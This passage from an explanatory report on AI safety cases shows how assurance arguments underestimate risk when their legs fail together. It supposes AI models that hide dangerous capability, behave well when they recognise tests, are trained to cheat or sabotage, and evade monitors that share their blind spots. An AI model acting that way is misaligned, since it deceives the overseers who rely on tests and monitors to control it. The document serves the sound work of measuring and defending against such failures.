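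Each leg then fails 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8% of the time. Multiplying the three failure rates as if the legs were independent gives a 0.03% chance that all three fail. The true chance is 0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.02³, or 1.25%, which is about 40 times higher. The table shows the results when only the chance of hidden capability changes.

| Chance of hidden capability | Each leg fails | Product of the three rates | True chance that all fail | Ratio |
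|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.0008% | 0.0008% | 1 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.0015% | 0.13% | 82 |
| 5% | 4.4% | 0.0085% | 0.63% | 73 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.03% | 1.25% | 40 |
| 20% | 11.6% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 16 |
| 50% | 26.0% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 3.6 |

The true chance is almost exactly one-eighth of the chance of hidden capability. Multiplying the rates is most misleading when hidden capability is unlikely but possible, which is also when each leg looks strong.

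Of the other two inputs, the 50% affects the joint rate far more than the 2%. Doubling the 2% to 4% raises the joint rate only from 1.25% to 1.26%, whereas raising the 50% to 90% takes it to 7.3%, and lowering it to 30% takes it to 0.27%. Ordinary tests mostly measure the 2%, because most of the models that developers test presumably have nothing to hide. If Larch used 2% as the failure rate of its strongest leg, its Fréchet upper bound on the joint rate would also be 2%, but with the 90% figure the true rate would be 7.3%, more than three times that bound.

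The model also assumes that the legs fail independently once the capability is hidden. If hidden capability were instead equally likely to defeat every leg or none, the joint failure rate would be 5% rather than 1.25%. Larch would need data to choose between the two figures.

Such data can be useful for estimating how often a second leg fails when the first has failed. In the original example, the second leg fails in 37% of those cases, while a leg taken alone fails 6.8% of the time. If two legs have failed, the third fails 49% of the time.

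Larch could also test for hidden capability directly. If a test caught 80% of models that have it and never raised a false alarm, a pass would reduce the chance of hidden capability from 10% to 2.2%, and the joint failure rate to 0.27%. This works only if the test catches the models that would also fool the other legs, which are probably the hardest to catch.

### The beta-factor in reliability engineering

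Engineers have long had to estimate how often backup components fail together. A common method uses the beta-factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. If each component fails at rate λ, the method splits λ into a rate of (1 − β)λ for independent failures and βλ for common-cause failures.

IEC 61508, the standard for safety electronics, suggests a β of 0.5% to 5% for programmable equipment and 1% to 10% for field equipment such as valves, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. These ranges look low beside the best field data from the oil industry. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and common-cause with the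 help of operating staff.

| Equipment | Dangerous failures found | Part of a common-cause event | Earlier handbook's β | Suggested β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested values are two to four times the old ones, which came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues conclude that past reliability calculations may have been too optimistic. The rates also differed greatly between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. The study therefore includes checklists on design, environment, and operation and maintenance that engineers can use to adjust β for a particular plant.

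For Larch's three legs, each with a 6.8% failure rate, the method gives:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With β at 5%, the joint failure rate is 0.37%, and with β at 20% it is 1.4%. A β of about 18% would reproduce the 1.25% from the hidden-capability model. But the two models have different implications for what Larch should do next. The beta-factor method assumes that a common cause makes every leg fail, so adding a fourth leg would leave the joint rate at about 1.2%. In the hidden-capability model, a fourth leg would hold half the time when the other three fail, so adding it would halve the rate to 0.63%. Larch might not be able to tell which model is right from data on three legs alone.

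Engineers look for coupling factors by asking whether components share a design, a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or an environment. This method transfers well to AI. Larch can ask whether its legs share testers, prompts, elicitation methods, a monitoring model, or the assumption that the model doesn't recognise tests. It would also be sensible to expect the first expert guesses to be too low, as they were for valves.

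The numbers themselves don't transfer. Hauge and colleagues could count failures among 1,120 regularly tested shutdown valves, many of them similar. Larch has one inability argument about one model, and an error in that argument might go unnoticed. Unlike a valve, a model may also behave differently when tested. The method fits the layers of a safeguard stack better, because Larch can run thousands of attacks through them and record each miss.

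### Two legs in a Bayesian network

The most careful study of dependence between arguments concerns ordinary software. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first leg is a test in which an oracle (the procedure that judges whether each response was right) finds no failures in thousands of simulated demands. The second leg is a proof that the program matches its specification.

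The testing leg would miss failures if its oracle were faulty, and the proof leg would show very little if its specification were faulty. These faults probably occur together, since engineers may use the same specification to decide what counts as a correct response.

Littlewood and Wright represent this as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities influence which others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities, so evidence about one changes the probabilities of the rest. Their network has six quantities: the system's true failure rate, whether the specification is right, whether the oracle is right, the results of the two legs, and whether the reviewer accepts the claim.

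In one example, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim. Both together leave much less, 4.5%, but multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt and the proof alone leaves 12%. Together they leave 6.2%, so adding the proof to the tests removes only about one percentage point of doubt.

How often a wrong specification and a faulty oracle occur together can matter more than how likely each one is. Littlewood and Wright take a case with 4,602 failure-free tests and a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8%, nearly 450 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong then. The overall chance of a faulty oracle can be 20% in both situations, so a reviewer who knew only the separate probabilities of the two faults could not tell which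 situation applied.

### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second leg can make a reviewer less confident. In their example, the reviewer starts with 80% confidence in the claim. A successful proof alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the proof to the tests increases the reviewer's doubt almost ninetyfold.

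This happens because, in the example, passing the proof is evidence that the specification is wrong. Hardly any software is perfect, so on these figures a program has less than a 1% chance of passing a proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that a program always passes against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore over 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, so the tests lose most of their value.

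They doubt that real experts would hold such beliefs, and leave open whether the effect occurs in practice. They could not find a case in their model where adding tests to a successful proof lowered confidence, and suspect that none exists.

The effect may be easier to produce with AI models, because a model can recognise a test. Suppose Larch thinks there is a 5% chance that its model recognises tests, and then gives it 1,000 staged opportunities to misbehave. Even a well-meaning model usually slips somewhere, so suppose a model has a 2% chance of a perfect score if it doesn't recognise tests and a 90% chance if it does. If the model gets a perfect score, the chance that it recognises tests rises from 5% to 70%.

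That result also weakens the inability leg. If Larch has 95% confidence in its capability tests when the model doesn't recognise them as tests and 60% when it does, the perfect audit lowers its confidence in that leg from 93% to 70%. The Fréchet bounds still hold when Larch has assessed all the legs on the same evidence, so it has to reassess every leg when new evidence arrives for one of them. Larch should also predict before the audit how many slips a well-meaning model would make, so that it can notice a suspiciously good result.

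Bloomfield and Rushby extend a similar network by adding a check on the quality of the specification from which the oracle comes, an approach that would suit AI. In their example, the chance that a faulty system passes its tests falls from 33% to 13%. They admit they plucked the probabilities "from the air", but the example shows why checking a shared assumption can be worth more than repeating the tests that rely on it. For Larch, the equivalent would be checking how well its testers can draw out a capability they know a model has.

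The approach is also laborious, and would be more so for AI. Analysts can't derive the network automatically from a safety case, because the case doesn't show how its legs influence each other. Littlewood and Wright needed 12 parameters for two greatly simplified legs. A third leg would add more, and an adversary that chooses when to hide would be harder to describe than a faulty oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building networks only for parts of an argument whose claims depend on each other in complicated ways.

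### Models trained to misbehave

Larch could measure dependence directly by building models that it knows are dangerous. It would train 60 models to hide a dangerous skill and a harmful goal, five with each of 12 methods, and mix them with 20 ordinary models. Three teams would then run the capability tests, the safeguard tests and the audits without knowing which models are which.

A leg fails if its team reaches a reassuring conclusion that Larch knows to be false. The capability team might report that a model can't do something it was trained to do. The safeguard team might report that the defences hold, even though the model gets through them in a sealed replica when told to try its hardest. The audit team might pass a model that has a harmful goal.

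Suppose that 15 of the 60 dangerous models fool the capability team, 12 fool the safeguard team and 18 fool the audit team. If the failures were independent, about one of the 60 would fool all three teams. If six do, chance is a very poor explanation, because it would produce six or more less than once in 1,000 experiments. Larch would estimate that 10% of such models defeat every leg, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 20%. The range would be wider if all six came from only two of the 12 training methods, because models trained by the same method are not independent.

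This experiment estimates how often the legs fail together if the model is hiding something, but not how likely the model is to be hiding something. If Larch puts that chance at 10%, the joint risk is about 1%, but the 10% is still a judgement.

Deliberately trained models may also differ from models that became deceptive without such training. They could be easier to catch, as Anthropic's have been, and the measured joint failure rate would then be too low. They could also be harder to catch, if Larch trained them to reveal their skill only after a password that no tester would guess. Larch should report results separately for each training method, so that reviewers can decide which ones resemble a realistic threat.

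The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic taught to cheat is partial evidence of this kind, because one fault in its training weakened more than one leg. But it is a single model, and Anthropic didn't run a full set of blind tests on it for every leg.

### Switching off one leg at a time

A second design tests whether a leg still works when the others have failed. Larch can give the model attack plans written by experts to make up for its inability, which can't be removed directly. To remove the model's good disposition, Larch can train a copy to attack. It can then run the same 400 staged attacks against the same safeguards in each condition. In the invented results below, the safeguards perform much worse.

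| Condition | Attacks the safeguards miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, told to attack | 4 of 400 | 1% |
| Model with expert attack plans | 48 of 400 | 12% |
| Model with expert plans, trained to attack | 100 of 400 | 25% |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the inability claim is wrong and, if it is, a 20% chance that the model is disposed to attack. When both of these legs fail, the safeguards' miss rate is 25%, so the joint risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5%. Using the 1% miss rate, which applies when the other two legs hold, would understate the joint risk as 0.02%.

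Larch could run this experiment for every major model, since it needs one specially trained copy instead of 60. But the experiment measures only how the safeguards depend on the other legs. To learn whether the audits fail in the same cases as the capability tests, Larch would still need models with known secrets.

### Records of near misses

Nuclear engineers estimate dependence from records of real failures. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published guidance for a database of common-cause failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plant operators' event reports and equipment failure records, code each relevant event in a standard way, and use the results to estimate parameters for risk assessments.

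AI companies could keep a similar shared record. Each entry would state which protections were in place, which failed, which held, and what the failed ones had in common. Near misses are especially useful because they show one protection failing while another works. If the record contained 40 cases in which a sandbox failed, and monitors missed 14 of them, the monitors' miss rate after a sandbox failure would be 35%. If monitors usually miss only 5% of cases, that would be strong evidence of dependence.

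The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could supply the first entries, but most came from cyber tests with some protections switched off. Rates from such tests, or from another company, may not apply to Larch's products, just as valve rates differed between oil installations.

The record would also leave out events that every protection missed. Larch could estimate their number the way ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen. Suppose its monitors find 30 incidents, a later search of transcripts finds 24, and 18 appear in both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. Larch has seen 36 different incidents, so about four are missing. But the method assumes the two searches are independent. If they tend to miss the same incidents, the true number is higher, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

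### Agreement between models' errors

If one model monitors another, or two models monitor together, Larch needs to know how often they make the same mistakes. It can measure this more easily than any other kind of dependence, because it needs only a set of transcripts with known answers.

Suppose Larch plants sabotage in 1,000 transcripts and gives them to two monitors, each of which misses 100. If their errors were independent, they would miss about ten of the same transcripts. If they miss 60 of the same transcripts, the pair misses 6% of the sabotage instead of 1%, and the second monitor catches only 40 of the 100 cases the first one missed. Larch could then try a monitor from another company, or give the second monitor different information, for example by removing the agent's reasoning, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

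The test should include sabotage that the agent produced as well as sabotage that people wrote. If a monitor from the agent's model family misses the agent's sabotage more often, the agent and its monitor share blind spots. Comparing two monitors would not show this if both came from that family.

AI agents may also help to write the safety case, so developers need to know whether agents can recognise dependence. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents' predictions on sets of correlated events. An agent that treats linked evidence as independent in these tests would probably make the same mistake when combining Larch's legs.

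### Are these numbers invented precision?

Critics of quantified confidence would object that most of these inputs are guesses, and that a result such as 1.25% makes them look like measurements. A formula can also hide a fatal weakness in an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example from Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. In one method, reducing the confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

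Littlewood and Wright are also wary, although they built a model themselves. They warn that someone who only ran the numbers through software might never notice how strangely the model can behave. They found this behavior by deriving the formulas and working out which assumptions caused it.

The usual reply is that assuming independence is also choosing a number. A developer that multiplies its legs' failure rates sets their dependence to zero, the most convenient value, without evidence. A developer that lists three legs and calls the result redundant makes the same assumption less visibly. The reply is convincing against both, but not against a developer that relies only on its strongest leg. That developer is using the Fréchet upper bound, under which the chance that all the legs fail is at most the failure rate of the strongest one, however dependent they are. This bound should be the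 default when there is no data on dependence.

Rough numbers can be good enough for a decision. Suppose Larch can say only that the chance of hidden capability is between 2% and 20%. In the worked model, the chance that all three legs fail is then 0.25% to 2.5%. If the board's limit is 5%, Larch passes whatever the exact figure is, and if the limit is 0.1%, it fails. A more precise estimate matters only if the limit falls inside the range, and then the board knows what Larch has to study next. The 50% failure rate should also be given as a range, because changing it can change the result just as much.

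Larch could make its estimate harder to misread by giving the board three figures: the product of the failure rates, the Fréchet upper bound, and a range from its model of common causes. In the hidden-capability example, the product is 0.03%, the upper bound is 6.8%, and the range is 0.25% to 2.5% if the probability of hidden capability is between 2% and 20%. The gap between the first two figures shows how much the estimate relies on the board accepting Larch's assumptions about dependence.
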